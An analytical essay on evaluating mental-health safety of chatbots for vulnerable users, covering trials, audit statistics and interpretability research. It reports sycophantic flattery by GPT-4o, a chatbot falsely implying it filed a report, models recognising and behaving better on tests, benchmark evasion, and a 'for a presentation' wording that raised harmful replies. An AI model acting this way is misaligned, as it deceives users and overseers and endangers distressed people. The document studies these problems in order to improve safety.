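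Luna's account fits these people better, but a company with hundreds of millions of users cannot study each person's circumstances the way a committee studies a research proposal. Even Palk and colleagues, who use Luna's framework, expect committees to keep referring to groups. The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024), which sets out ethical principles for medical research, accommodates both accounts by stating that the factors behind vulnerability may be fixed or may change with context.

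The definition of vulnerability affects which products the argument for necessity covers. A rule about "deployment to vulnerable users" could apply to a special class of products if vulnerability means belonging to a listed group, but it covers nearly every general-purpose chatbot if almost anyone can become vulnerable during a conversation.

### Why a chatbot can't simply turn vulnerable users away

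In October 2025 OpenAI estimated what percentage of ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress in a given week. The Decoder, a technology news site, converted the percentages into numbers of people, based on about 800 million weekly users.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number per 800 million | Number per billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 700,000 |
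| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) warns that some users fall into more than one category, so adding the rows together would count some people more than once. Depending on the overlap, the total among 800 million users could be between 1.2 million and just under 3 million. The figures count people who show signs of distress, not people whom ChatGPT has harmed. They are also rough, because even an accurate detector flags many people who don't have a condition this rare.

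Hospital records, by contrast, probably undercount cases. PsyPost reports that researchers in Denmark searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for the words "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", along with twenty misspellings. One of the researchers, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, told Neuroscience News that they had found only "the tip of the iceberg", because they could find a case only if staff had written it down.

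As many as 13% of Americans aged 12 to 21 use generative AI for mental health advice, according to RAND data cited in Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis*. The figure is 22% among those aged 18 to 21, the peak years for the onset of psychosis.

Whatever their legal force, terms that forbid using a chatbot for suicide or self-harm do little to protect suicidal people, who break them by asking about suicide. When the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, the company replied that he had broken its terms, which prohibit using ChatGPT for "suicide" or "self-harm", according to PolitiFact.

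Age is the easiest characteristic to act on. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) explains that since August 2026 the company has moved users into a teen version if they give an age from 13 to 17 or its system estimates that they are under 18. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT* reports that the system uses signals such as the times when someone uses ChatGPT, the age of the account and the age entered at signup. These signals are indirect, and a teenager on a parent's old account could easily pass for an adult. Even if the system identified every teenager correctly, that would not be enough. Bonifacic's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the child safety group Common Sense Media called the teen version an unacceptable risk after finding that it failed in five key areas.

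Users don't report being manic when they sign up, so the software would have to infer it from what they write. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a user of Ash, a mental health chatbot, who had devised a code of shapes and colours for self-harm, in which black meant "intensely thinking of it". When the user later wrote only in the code, Ash's safety classifier did not react. OpenAI also acknowledges that an ordinary-looking request may become worrying only when read alongside earlier messages. It is still unclear how much anyone can infer from chats. A planned study by UCSF and Stanford, described in UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, may show whether logs can reveal who is in an acute crisis.

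Even a very good detector would be a poor basis for excluding people. Suppose it catches 95% of users with signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. With 800 million weekly users, it would correctly flag 532,000 people, miss 28,000 and wrongly flag about 8 million, so the share of flagged users who really show such signs would be

$$\frac{532{,}000}{532{,}000 + 7{,}994{,}400} \approx 6\%.$$

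That may be acceptable if a flag only makes the chatbot more careful, but it would be indefensible if a flag closed the account. Excluding users can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. Pendse and colleagues cite interviews with users who felt shocked and rejected when a safety mechanism cut off a conversation, and some of them then wrote prompts to get around it.

### More evidence, or a different kind?

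Vulnerability seems to raise the standard that a company should meet before release. Let $p$ be the probability, given the company's evidence, that its chatbot is safe enough for these users. Let $H$ be the harm from releasing a chatbot that is not safe enough, and $B$ the benefit lost by withholding one that is. Release has the better expected result when

$$pB > (1-p)H, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{H}{H+B}.$$

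If $H$ and $B$ are equal, the company needs to be 50% sure the product is safe. If $H$ is nine times as large as $B$, it needs to be 90% sure, and if $H$ is 99 times as large, 99% sure. Real products don't divide neatly into safe and unsafe, and some people would reject a standard based on expected results. But the formula sets only how sure the company must be, not what kind of evidence it must have, so a higher threshold requires mechanistic understanding only if no other evidence can raise $p$ far enough.

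A bad reply can do more harm when the user is vulnerable, so $H$ is larger. For example, a bad reply to a suicidal person may contribute to a death. Because some of the harm is irreversible, the company needs more evidence before release and can't rely as heavily on fixing problems afterward.

The amount of testing needed grows quickly as the acceptable failure rate falls. If 3,000 test conversations without a serious failure can rule out only failure rates above about one in 1,000, ruling out rates above one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 such conversations, and they would have to resemble the conversations of the users at risk. A company can generate that many with simulated users, but it could never recruit enough people in a first manic episode, and it would be wrong to wait for a few of them to come to harm.

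If counting failures can't establish a low enough failure rate, a company may need a different kind of evidence. Complete knowledge of why the model endorses or challenges a grandiose plan could provide it. But the company could also reduce $H$, for instance by having the chatbot hand certain conversations to a person, which would lower the standard it has to meet. Graver harm therefore means that ordinary testing may not be enough for some releases, but it doesn't show that mechanistic understanding is the only remedy.

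**Vulnerable users may be less able to check what a model tells them.** Pendse and colleagues draw on clinical research suggesting that people in distress jump to conclusions more easily and struggle to reflect on new information. Acute distress may also make people more likely to accept a statement as fact and act on it, particularly if it seems to come from an authority. One interviewee described ChatGPT's advice as "pure science". In another case, a chatbot told a woman that she wasn't schizophrenic, and she stopped taking her medication.

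Suppose calm users act on one in ten bad replies and distressed users act on five in ten. A trial with calm volunteers would then underestimate by a factor of five how often the same chatbot leads distressed users to act on bad advice. The obvious remedy is to test it with people in distress, under supervision. Mechanistic understanding might help engineers make bad replies rarer, but it would not restore the user's ability to check a reply.

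But distress also changes what people write. A man who believes his neighbours are spying on him may offer more evidence each time the chatbot agrees. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) cites research suggesting that psychological risk often builds up over many turns instead of coming from a single bad reply. Developers can't test every possible long conversation, and emotional disclosures may shift a model away from its usual behaviour. If developers knew what makes a model start agreeing, they could choose better test conversations and perhaps predict how the model behaves in untested ones. This seems to be the best reason to want mechanistic understanding, although partial understanding might be enough to improve the tests.

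A chatbot's users usually have no doctor to notice that they are getting worse and step in. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that could not keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages. OpenAI said in 2025 that it might refer imminent threats against others to the police, but that it was not referring self-harm cases, to respect users' privacy. Alerts to parents are another partial substitute, but *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, October 2026) reported that they had not worked as intended.

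When a company wants to sell a prescription drug over the counter in the United States, regulators often ask for studies of whether ordinary people can tell from the label if the drug is suitable for them. These studies test neither the drug's effects nor its mechanism. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be evidence about the whole service, such as whether it recognises someone it can't safely help and whether that person then reaches a human being. Testers can check whether an alert reaches a parent, for example, without knowing anything about the model's internals.

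Someone who thinks mechanistic understanding is necessary could reply that clinicians also handle situations nobody planned for, so a developer who deploys a model without clinicians must be able to foresee those situations. The point is reasonable for a chatbot that works entirely alone. It is weaker if a trained person can take over, though staffing such a service around the clock would be expensive.

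### The cost of withholding help

Vulnerability can increase $B$ as well as $H$. Stamatis and colleagues cite an estimate that only 6.9% of people with mental health disorders worldwide receive effective treatment. In the United States, 137 million people live in areas with a shortage of mental health professionals. Fewer than one in five psychiatrists can see new patients, and median waits run from 43 to 67 days. Several of Stamatis's team work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, so they have an interest in stressing the need, but the figures come from other sources. Users interviewed in the studies that Pendse and colleagues review mostly turned to chatbots when they were in intense distress and had no other support they could reach or afford.

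If vulnerability makes both $H$ and $B$ ten times as large, the threshold doesn't change. So the standard may be higher for someone who already has a good therapist than for someone facing a two-month wait, even if both are equally ill. This is uncomfortable because it seems to accept worse products for people with fewer options. It also holds only if the chatbot helps, which has to be shown in trials and can't be inferred from a shortage of therapists. Even someone waiting for a therapist may have other care to lose, for example if a chatbot persuades them to stop taking medication.

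The benefit to teenagers is easy to exaggerate in the same way. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) compares keeping teenagers off AI until adulthood to keeping an earlier generation off the internet. It reports that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity in a single week. That figure is a good reason not to exclude teenagers from homework help, but it is weak evidence on whether a teenager in crisis is better off with ChatGPT than without it.

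Withholding a model from vulnerable people also limits what researchers can learn about helping them. The revised Declaration of Helsinki requires researchers to weigh the harms of excluding vulnerable people from a study against the harms of including them. Slides in the American Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki Revision Process 2024* (2024) attribute "enormous gaps in medical knowledge" to excluding them by default. Palk and colleagues write that researchers in psychiatric genetics sometimes leave out inpatients because it is easier to get approval to study outpatients. Leaving out the most severely ill people may delay better treatments for them.

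The usual justification for excluding inpatients is that they can't give valid consent, but Palk and colleagues find this too sweeping. Many people with schizophrenia score as well as control participants on tests of decision-making capacity, and teaching can improve the scores of others. A committee that accepts such a test for outpatients has no obvious reason not to offer it to inpatients.

Leaving vulnerable people out of trials is worse for chatbots than for drugs in one respect. A drug company that excludes suicidal patients from a trial can warn doctors not to prescribe the drug to them, but a chatbot company that excludes them will still have suicidal users on the day of release, without a trial's consent process, monitoring and stopping rules. The World Medical Association permits research with particularly vulnerable people if it responds to their needs, they stand to benefit, and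 either researchers could not do it with less vulnerable people or leaving them out would deepen existing disparities. A supervised trial of crisis support could meet these conditions. The Association asks researchers to provide specific support and protections and to be confident that they can manage the risks, but it does not ask them to know how an intervention works before they study it.

### What a company owes the user

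Someone could accept all this and still think that a company wrongs distressed users if it doesn't explain to them how its chatbot works. This is a claim about respect and consent, and it would hold even if the chatbot never harmed anyone. In *The Agony of Opacity*, Pendse and colleagues argue that chatbots should meet a higher standard of interpretability for users in severe distress than for ordinary users.

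Pendse and colleagues take informed consent in mental health care as their model, and describe it as a continuing dialogue between therapist and client rather than a form to sign. Therapists often begin with role induction, in which they explain what they can and cannot do, why the therapy might help, and that the client is the expert on their own life. Pendse and colleagues suggest that when a conversation turns to mental health, a chatbot could similarly describe its role and limits, including the kind of data it was trained on. It could then ask what kind of support the person wants and stick to that.

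Pendse and colleagues also propose advance directives, in which users describe how they behave when a crisis is coming and what they want the chatbot to do about it. A woman who has had manic episodes might ask it to suggest calling her sister if she starts writing about grand plans at four in the morning. This fits Luna's advice to help people protect themselves, and it lets people consent while well to measures they might reject when ill. It would help the man in his first episode less, because he had no reason to expect one. Pendse and colleagues would therefore invite everyone to write a directive, though many people would probably decline.

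None of this shows users how the model works inside. Pendse and colleagues avoid the word "explainability" because they think an explanation casts the user as a passive recipient of knowledge from an authority. They worry that extra information may make a reply look more valid and the user less watchful. Showing the model's reasoning could also hurt users, who may feel manipulated if they read that the chatbot's next step is to persuade them to change their beliefs. Pendse and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 1% of papers on explainability and interpretability used human participants to test whether the explanations were understandable. They accept that their own proposals need testing too, and any added step may drive away people who came because a chatbot was easy to use.

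Most of their proposals don't depend on mechanistic understanding, and a company that understood its model perfectly could still tell users nothing about it. Developers need such understanding, if at all, to predict what the model will do, whereas users need to know what they are dealing with and how much weight to give its replies.

The two needs overlap after something has gone wrong. Pendse and colleagues describe a man who felt that ChatGPT had misled him into delusions of saving the world. He tried to report it, and ChatGPT falsely gave the impression that it had filed a report. When he contacted OpenAI's support team, he got boilerplate replies. Pendse and colleagues want companies to set up teams that investigate such complaints and tell the person why the model may have behaved as it did. A team could work out part of the explanation from the chat log and the model's instructions,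 but a fuller explanation would require some knowledge of the model's internals.

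## What trials and tests of chatbots can and cannot establish

The best-known evidence that a chatbot can help people in distress is a randomised trial of Therabot, a program that researchers at Dartmouth College have been developing since 2019. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau used online advertisements to recruit 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave Therabot to 106 and put the other 104 on a waiting list. For four weeks the app prompted its users every day, and for another four they could use it without prompts.

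Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms fell by an average of 51% among users with depression and 31% among those with anxiety. Among those at risk of an eating disorder, concerns about weight and body image fell by 19%. These figures compare users with their own condition at the start. Some would have improved anyway, since people tend to look for help when they feel worst, but all three groups also improved significantly more than the people on the waiting list.

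The trial compared Therabot with a waiting list, where people got nothing, so it can't separate the effect of Therabot's replies from the effects of daily attention and the expectation of getting better. Nicholas Jacobson, the senior author, compared the results to those of the best outpatient therapy, but no group in the trial received therapy.

The participants also had more protection than ordinary chatbot users. According to the FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), Jacobson told an advisory committee that staff monitored every message in near real time. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, some of which gave medical advice. With about 100 active users sending 260 messages each, that is roughly one correction for every 2,000 messages. The rate is low,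 but the trial tested a chatbot supervised by clinicians, and nobody knows what those 13 replies would have led to if they had gone uncorrected. Michael Heinz, the first author, concluded that no generative AI agent is ready to work fully autonomously in mental health.

### Larger trials with mixed results

*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, published in April 2026, describes a trial nearly five times as large. ReachMD reports that the researchers randomised 995 distressed university students to a chatbot called Kai (336), face-to-face therapy (331) or a control group (328). After 12 weeks, the Kai group scored 2.17 points lower than the therapy group on a 21-point anxiety scale (95% confidence interval 1.67 to 2.67). EurekAlert! describes a human support team, available at all hours, which the software alerted when it detected acute distress.

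*Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health* reports a trial of very similar design that excluded students with a severe psychiatric disorder. Only 64.4% of the 977 participants completed the three-month follow-up. If people who got worse were more likely to drop out, the results would understate any harm.

Other trials have found no benefit. Yesil (2026), in *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress*, summarises a US trial that gave 400 pregnant women and new parents from minority groups either a maternal health chatbot or a monthly children's book. After a year, the difference between the groups was 0.10 points on the same anxiety scale (−0.77 to 0.96) and −0.23 points on a depression scale (−1.05 to 0.59). Participants did not have to be distressed to enrol, so many may have had few symptoms to reduce. Those who used the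 chatbot more were more anxious, but anxious people may have turned to it more often.

A meta-analysis, *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, found a moderate effect on depression across ten studies (0.40 standard deviations) and essentially none on anxiety across eight. It is unclear whether a chatbot has to be built for therapy to help. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomised 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or assessments alone. Both chatbots reduced depression scores compared with assessments alone, and they did not differ significantly. By contrast, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Effectiveness of a Psychological Counseling Domain-Specific Chatbot (Nancy)*, found that their counselling chatbot did better than ChatGPT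 over 28 days.

Trials of this size can support the claim that a particular version of a chatbot, with staff on call, reduced symptoms on average in people like the participants over a couple of months. They provide very little evidence about rare harm.

### What a clean record can rule out

Medical Dialogues' *Conversational AI platform provides Modest Mental Health Benefits in Students* reports that the Kai trial found no serious adverse effects. But if a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 1,000, there would still be a 71% chance of there being no such harm in a trial that gave it to 336 people ($0.999^{336} \approx 0.71$), and a 90% chance with Therabot's 106 users.

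The general rule is easy to derive. If serious failures occur at rate $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent conversations is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that would still give a clean record 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and use $3/n$ as the upper 95% confidence bound on the failure rate.

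| Conversations with no serious failure | Upper bound on the rate | Failures per million it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |

The true rate may be far below this upper bound, or even zero. One failure does not ruin the case, because it raises the bound only from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$. If we count people instead of conversations, the bound on serious harm for the 336 students who used Kai is about 0.9%, which would allow up to 9,000 cases in a million users.

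This arithmetic works for failures a reviewer can recognise individually, such as a reply that encourages self-harm. It works less well for outcomes that also happen without chatbots. Suppose one in 1,000 people with depression attempts suicide during an eight-week trial, and a chatbot doubles that rate. Researchers would need about 23,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

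### When the test conversations are the wrong ones

The rule of three assumes that every conversation adds new information. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) evaluated 32,555 simulated conversations with teenagers, but these cover 18 chatbots, each with and without instructions for talking to teenagers, which leaves about 900 conversations for each combination. All of them are variations on 106 basic scenarios. If a chatbot's behaviour depends mostly on the scenario, $n$ is closer to 106 than to 900, and a chatbot with no failures in the test could still have a failure rate of nearly 3%.

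In that study, when the simulated teenager pushed back on an answer, chatbots without the special instructions were 10 to 12 percentage points more likely to overstep safe limits on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse. This was true of more than 80% of the chatbots. A test in which teenagers politely accept the first answer would have missed this increase.

The rule also assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones. The overall failure rate is an average over different kinds of conversation,

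$$r = \sum_g w_g r_g,$$

where $w_g$ is the share of real conversations of kind $g$ and $r_g$ is the failure rate within that kind. Suppose that 2% of real conversations are long ones with someone who is losing touch with reality, and the chatbot fails in 10% of them but nowhere else. The overall rate is then 1 in 500. A company that tests 3,000 short conversations with calm users will see no failures and calculate an upper bound of 1 in 1,000, half the true rate. Running 300,000 more tests of the same kind would make the bound look better and leave it just as wrong.

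The company could instead sample real conversations at random, but it would need about 150,000 of them to get 3,000 of the dangerous kind. It would need far fewer conversations if it simulated the dangerous kind directly and calculated a separate bound for it. To do this, the company has to know which kinds are dangerous and imitate them well.

### Twenty thousand real conversations

In a study first released in January 2026, Stamatis and colleagues compared benchmark results for the mental health chatbot Ash with its performance in real use. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash and helped fund a fifth author's research.

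Researchers gave four published tests to the model behind Ash and to general-purpose models from several companies. On two of the tests, one of plainly unsafe requests and one of repeated attempts to extract information about self-harm, nearly every model gave safe replies nearly every time. But on a third, from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Ash produced harmful content in 6.2% of its replies, while the other six models ranged from 17.2% for DeepSeek V3 to 52.0% for GPT-5.1. A company could therefore call GPT-5.1 almost perfectly safe or alarmingly unsafe, depending on which test it quoted.

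Small changes in wording also made a large difference. When the researchers followed up with "This is for a presentation", Ash's rate of harmful replies to prompts about self-harm and suicide rose from 0.4% to 10%. Each percentage comes from 1,000 replies, but to only ten prompts, each repeated 100 times.

The remaining benchmark measured how often models directly answered questions about suicide. When asked for the best online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, Ash gave a direct answer 25% of the time and GPT-5.1 every time. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that Ash could simply be avoiding the questions, which would look safe on many benchmarks without helping anyone.

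The researchers randomly sampled 10,000 real conversations from September and 10,000 from December 2025. A language model checked each conversation four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and flagged 800. Ash's safety classifier, which shows users a banner with crisis resources, had already caught 456 of these. Clinicians read the other 344 and confirmed such signs in 80. In 77 of those, the chatbot itself had offered crisis resources. The three failures involved self-harm without suicidal intent.

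The paper's headline failure rate is 3 in 800, or 0.38%, but the 800 conversations include 264 in which clinicians found no risk. Among the 80 conversations with genuine risk that the classifier missed, the chatbot failed in 3, or 3.75%. Both figures are correct, but the second is more informative about how well the chatbot does when the classifier fails.

Clinicians also read 600 conversations chosen at random, without knowing what the software had flagged, and found no failures. Stamatis and colleagues apply the rule of three and get an upper bound of 0.5% on the failure rate. That bound is low mainly because only six of the 600 conversations contained any sign of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, so most gave Ash no opportunity to fail in this way. Zero failures in six is compatible with a failure rate of up to 39% among the people who needed help.

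The study also covers only users who agreed to share their data, and it did not look for delusions, mania or eating disorders. The benchmarks tested the model alone while the audit covered the whole product, so the better results in real use don't show that the benchmarks exaggerate the danger. Counting crisis resources is also a crude measure of safety. In one of the three failures, the user left feedback saying the urge to self-harm had gone away after the conversation.

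Still, the audit found cases that no benchmark contained, such as the user who wrote about self-harm in a private code. A general-purpose chatbot company could also gather this kind of evidence on a much larger scale.

### Delusion-related language over long conversations

Some failures are visible only across several replies. In *AI Psychosis* (March 2026), Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues tested whether chatbots amplify delusion-related language over 34 turns. They selected 1,166 Reddit users who had posted at least 100 times in communities about experiences such as paranoia, hearing voices and feeling unreal, and matched them with users who wrote about subjects like cooking and engineering. A small language model then used five of each person's posts to imitate them in conversations with GPT-5, a Llama model and a Qwen model.

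A classifier trained on Reddit posts scored each message from 0 to 1 for delusion-related language. Scores rose over the conversation when the simulated user came from the first group, with slopes between +0.018 and +0.021 for the three models, and fell slightly for the comparison group (−0.012 to −0.014). The pattern was the same over 20 and 50 turns. Scores rose fastest in conversations about whether the world is real. In such a conversation, a chatbot might say that some philosophers have proposed simulation theories, which is true, and a reviewer who saw only that remark would probably approve it.

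The implications for people are less clear. The simulated user is also a language model, and it may exaggerate its character as the conversation goes on, regardless of what the chatbot does. The classifier learned from community membership, and human raters agreed with its source labels only 80% of the time. Several of the communities are about depersonalisation, in which people feel unreal but usually know that the feeling is misleading, so a high score does not necessarily indicate a delusion. Shimgekar and colleagues make no clinical claims and describe the simulations as stress tests.

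Part of the experiment suggests that the chatbot's replies matter. When the researchers gave the chatbot the current score before each reply, the trend reversed, with slopes of −0.017 to −0.019. The simulated users had not changed, so the difference must have come from what the chatbot wrote. This required neither retraining the models nor looking at their activations, so it is a good example of a fix that needs no mechanistic understanding. It would have to work with real people before anyone relied on it.

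### An update that passed its tests

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of it praising terrible ideas and endorsing a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days and said the model had become sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

According to OpenAI, the new version did well on standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and went ahead with the release. It later traced the sycophancy partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened another signal that kept sycophancy in check.

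A trial that measures whether users like a model will tend to favour a flattering one, just as counting extra heartbeats favoured the drugs in CAST. Including more users would only have measured the wrong outcome more precisely.

Both sides of the argument about necessity can use this case. Someone who thinks mechanistic understanding is necessary can say that engineers who understood how the ratings were changing the model would have foreseen the result, which the tests did not detect. A critic can answer that nobody needed to look inside the model to notice the flattery. The expert testers noticed it by talking to the model, users noticed it within days, and OpenAI's remedy was to add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to testers' doubts. Here the missing knowledge was easy to get from the model's behaviour once someone thought to look for it.

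### Lawsuits and reports of harm

Several families have sued chatbot companies over the deaths of relatives. In 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and several others, but a settlement does not establish that a chatbot caused a death. In their study of online discussions, Zhu and colleagues mention Amaurie Lacey, a 17-year-old who died in June 2025 after a chatbot reportedly answered questions about a method of suicide.

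The parents of Adam Raine allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with their son and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. If that count is right, an audit that only checked whether the chatbot offered crisis resources might have recorded many of his conversations as successes.

*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 reports from people who said that a chatbot had harmed their own mental health or that of a relative or friend. The reports often described delusional beliefs, intensive use and a chatbot that seemed to confirm the beliefs, followed by isolation, broken relationships, hospital admission or the loss of a job. These people chose to come forward, and nobody knows how many others used chatbots in the same way without harm, so the reports can't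 establish a rate of harm. Like the complaints in court, they are more useful for deciding what to simulate in tests.

### Models that recognise a test

Even a well-chosen set of test conversations can give misleading results if the model treats them differently from real ones. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. In 2025, Needham and colleagues asked models to tell test transcripts from real ones. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an area under the curve of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

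Recognising a test does no harm by itself. The trouble starts if the model then behaves better than it would with a real user, which doesn't require anything like a plan to deceive. Training may simply have rewarded careful answers to prompts that look like tests. Suppose a model recognises a share $a$ of the test conversations and behaves perfectly in all of those. Only the others can reveal a failure, so the upper bound becomes

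$$\frac{3}{n(1-a)}.$$

If the model detects nine tests in ten, 3,000 test conversations without a failure provide only as much evidence as 300, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If it detects every test, the results are no evidence of how it behaves with real users. The model could also make the opposite error, treating a suicidal user as a fictional character and continuing the story.

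Simulated patients may be especially easy for a model to recognise. Stamatis and colleagues cite research showing that even advanced models tend to produce unrealistically agreeable users. Companies can make tests harder to spot by replaying real conversations partway and letting the new model continue, if the users have consented. Some researchers check a model's activations for signs that it has recognised a test, but reviewing what the model did in real use avoids much of the problem.

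How much this matters for distressed users is uncertain. A model that flatters everyone will flatter testers too, as GPT-4o did. The concern is greater for obvious crises, because a message that openly mentions suicide looks like many published test questions, while real users are often indirect.

### How far more behavioural evidence could go

Most of these weaknesses can be remedied without mechanistic understanding. If short tests miss gradual harm, companies can run longer ones. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) simulate users with particular psychiatric vulnerabilities and score every exchange on 13 kinds of risk. They found the highest risk where ordinary supportive behaviour reinforced the user's particular problem, as repeated reassurance might for someone with compulsive doubts. That is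 a fairly specific prediction about where a chatbot will fail, based on knowledge of psychiatry rather than of the model.

Scoring so many conversations requires software, which has to be checked too. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) compared an automated test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk with the independent judgments of licensed clinicians. Agreement between the test and the clinicians on simulated conversations is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the simulated users resemble real ones.

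Releasing a chatbot in stages would test it on real users while limiting the harm. For example, a company could first open its chatbot for 3,000 conversations monitored by clinicians, as in the Therabot trial. If there are no serious failures, the rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, so the next 30,000 conversations should contain at most about 30. If those also have none, the rate is probably below 1 in 10,000, so the company could hold ten times as many conversations in the next stage and still expect at most about 30 serious failures. An FDA advisory committee has suggested a similar start under clinicians' supervision.

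Review need not take a prohibitive amount of time. If software selected conversations at the rate it did in the Ash audit, clinicians would read about 5,200 of the 300,000. At five minutes each, that would take around 430 hours. The software would miss some failures, so clinicians would also have to read a random sample of the rest. That sample would need to be large, because only six of the 600 conversations in Ash's sample were risky.

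People who think mechanistic understanding is necessary have two good objections to relying on monitoring. First, monitoring finds a failure only after it has happened to somebody, and up to 30 serious failures per stage is a lot if some of them are deaths. Clinicians watching live can stop some of these failures, but they can't do this in a release to millions of people. Second, monitoring misses harm that never appears in the chat, such as when a user stops taking medication and doesn't mention it. To find such harm, companies could follow up a sample of consenting users for several months, which would be slow and expensive but is normal in medicine.

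The count of clean conversations also starts again whenever the model changes. OpenAI's update to GPT-4o made it sycophantic within days, and a record of 300,000 clean conversations with the previous version would not have predicted this. A company can repeat the stages for every update, or update less often, but it can't apply the old bound to the new model without reason to believe that the relevant behaviour has stayed the same.

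## Measuring and correcting a chatbot's drift from inside the model

Developers might use measurements taken inside a model to detect a problem before a harmful reply reaches anyone, or software might use them to correct the model while it is still writing. These measurements would serve much the same purpose as the blood test for lithium.

The nearest equivalent for a chatbot talking to a distressed person is *The Assistant Axis* by Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026). They measured how far a model had drifted from its usual character as a helpful assistant, examined which conversations caused the drift, and tested whether preventing it made the model's replies safer.

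### A scale from consultant to ghost

In the first stage of training, a language model learns to imitate every sort of character in its training text. Later training teaches it to play one of them, the assistant, by default. Lu and colleagues wanted to know where the assistant is located relative to the other characters in the model's activations.

The researchers studied three models with public weights: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They used another language model to help list 275 roles, from editor and consultant to jester, ghost and hive. For each role, they combined five instructions with the same 240 questions to get 1,200 replies. A judge model checked whether each reply played the role. The researchers then averaged the activations over the replies that did, which gave them a vector, or list of numbers, for the model's typical internal state in that role.

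The researchers compared the vectors using principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points is most spread out. In all three models, this direction ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The default assistant was very close to the consultants' end. The roles' positions along this direction were also similar across the three models, with correlations above 0.92.

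The Assistant Axis itself is simpler to calculate:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{assistant}} - \bar{h}_{\text{roles}},$$

where $\bar{h}_{\text{assistant}}$ is the model's average activation when it answers as itself and $\bar{h}_{\text{roles}}$ is the average over the roles it fully played. This direction is similar to the one from the principal component analysis. The projection of an activation $h$ onto it, written $\langle h, v \rangle$, is a single number that is high when the model's internal state resembles the assistant's and low when it resembles that of a model playing someone else.

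Lu and colleagues also pushed activations along the axis while the models answered questions, to check that it affects behaviour. Qwen normally gave its real name even when told to act as a debugger. When pushed away from the assistant end, it claimed to be a software developer called Alex Carter with more than ten years' experience. Stronger pushes often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Pushing towards the assistant end made the models less likely to comply with harmful requests. The axis therefore has some influence on behaviour, but it leaves out much of the variation in activations. In ordinary chat replies, all the directions that distinguish the roles together accounted for only 19% to 34% of it.

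### Which conversations move a model

Persona drift occurs when a model moves away from its trained assistant character during a conversation. To see when this happens, Lu and colleagues simulated four kinds of conversation: coding help, writing help, therapy-like talks about emotional problems, and philosophical discussions about AI. Three other models (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) played the users, working from short biographies and lists of topics. The researchers ran 100 conversations of each kind, with up to 15 turns in each, and people checked that the transcripts seemed natural.

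The models stayed close to the assistant end throughout coding and writing conversations but drifted much further away in therapy-like and philosophical ones. This happened with all three models, whichever model played the user, even though none of the simulated users was trying to trick the chatbot into misbehaving.

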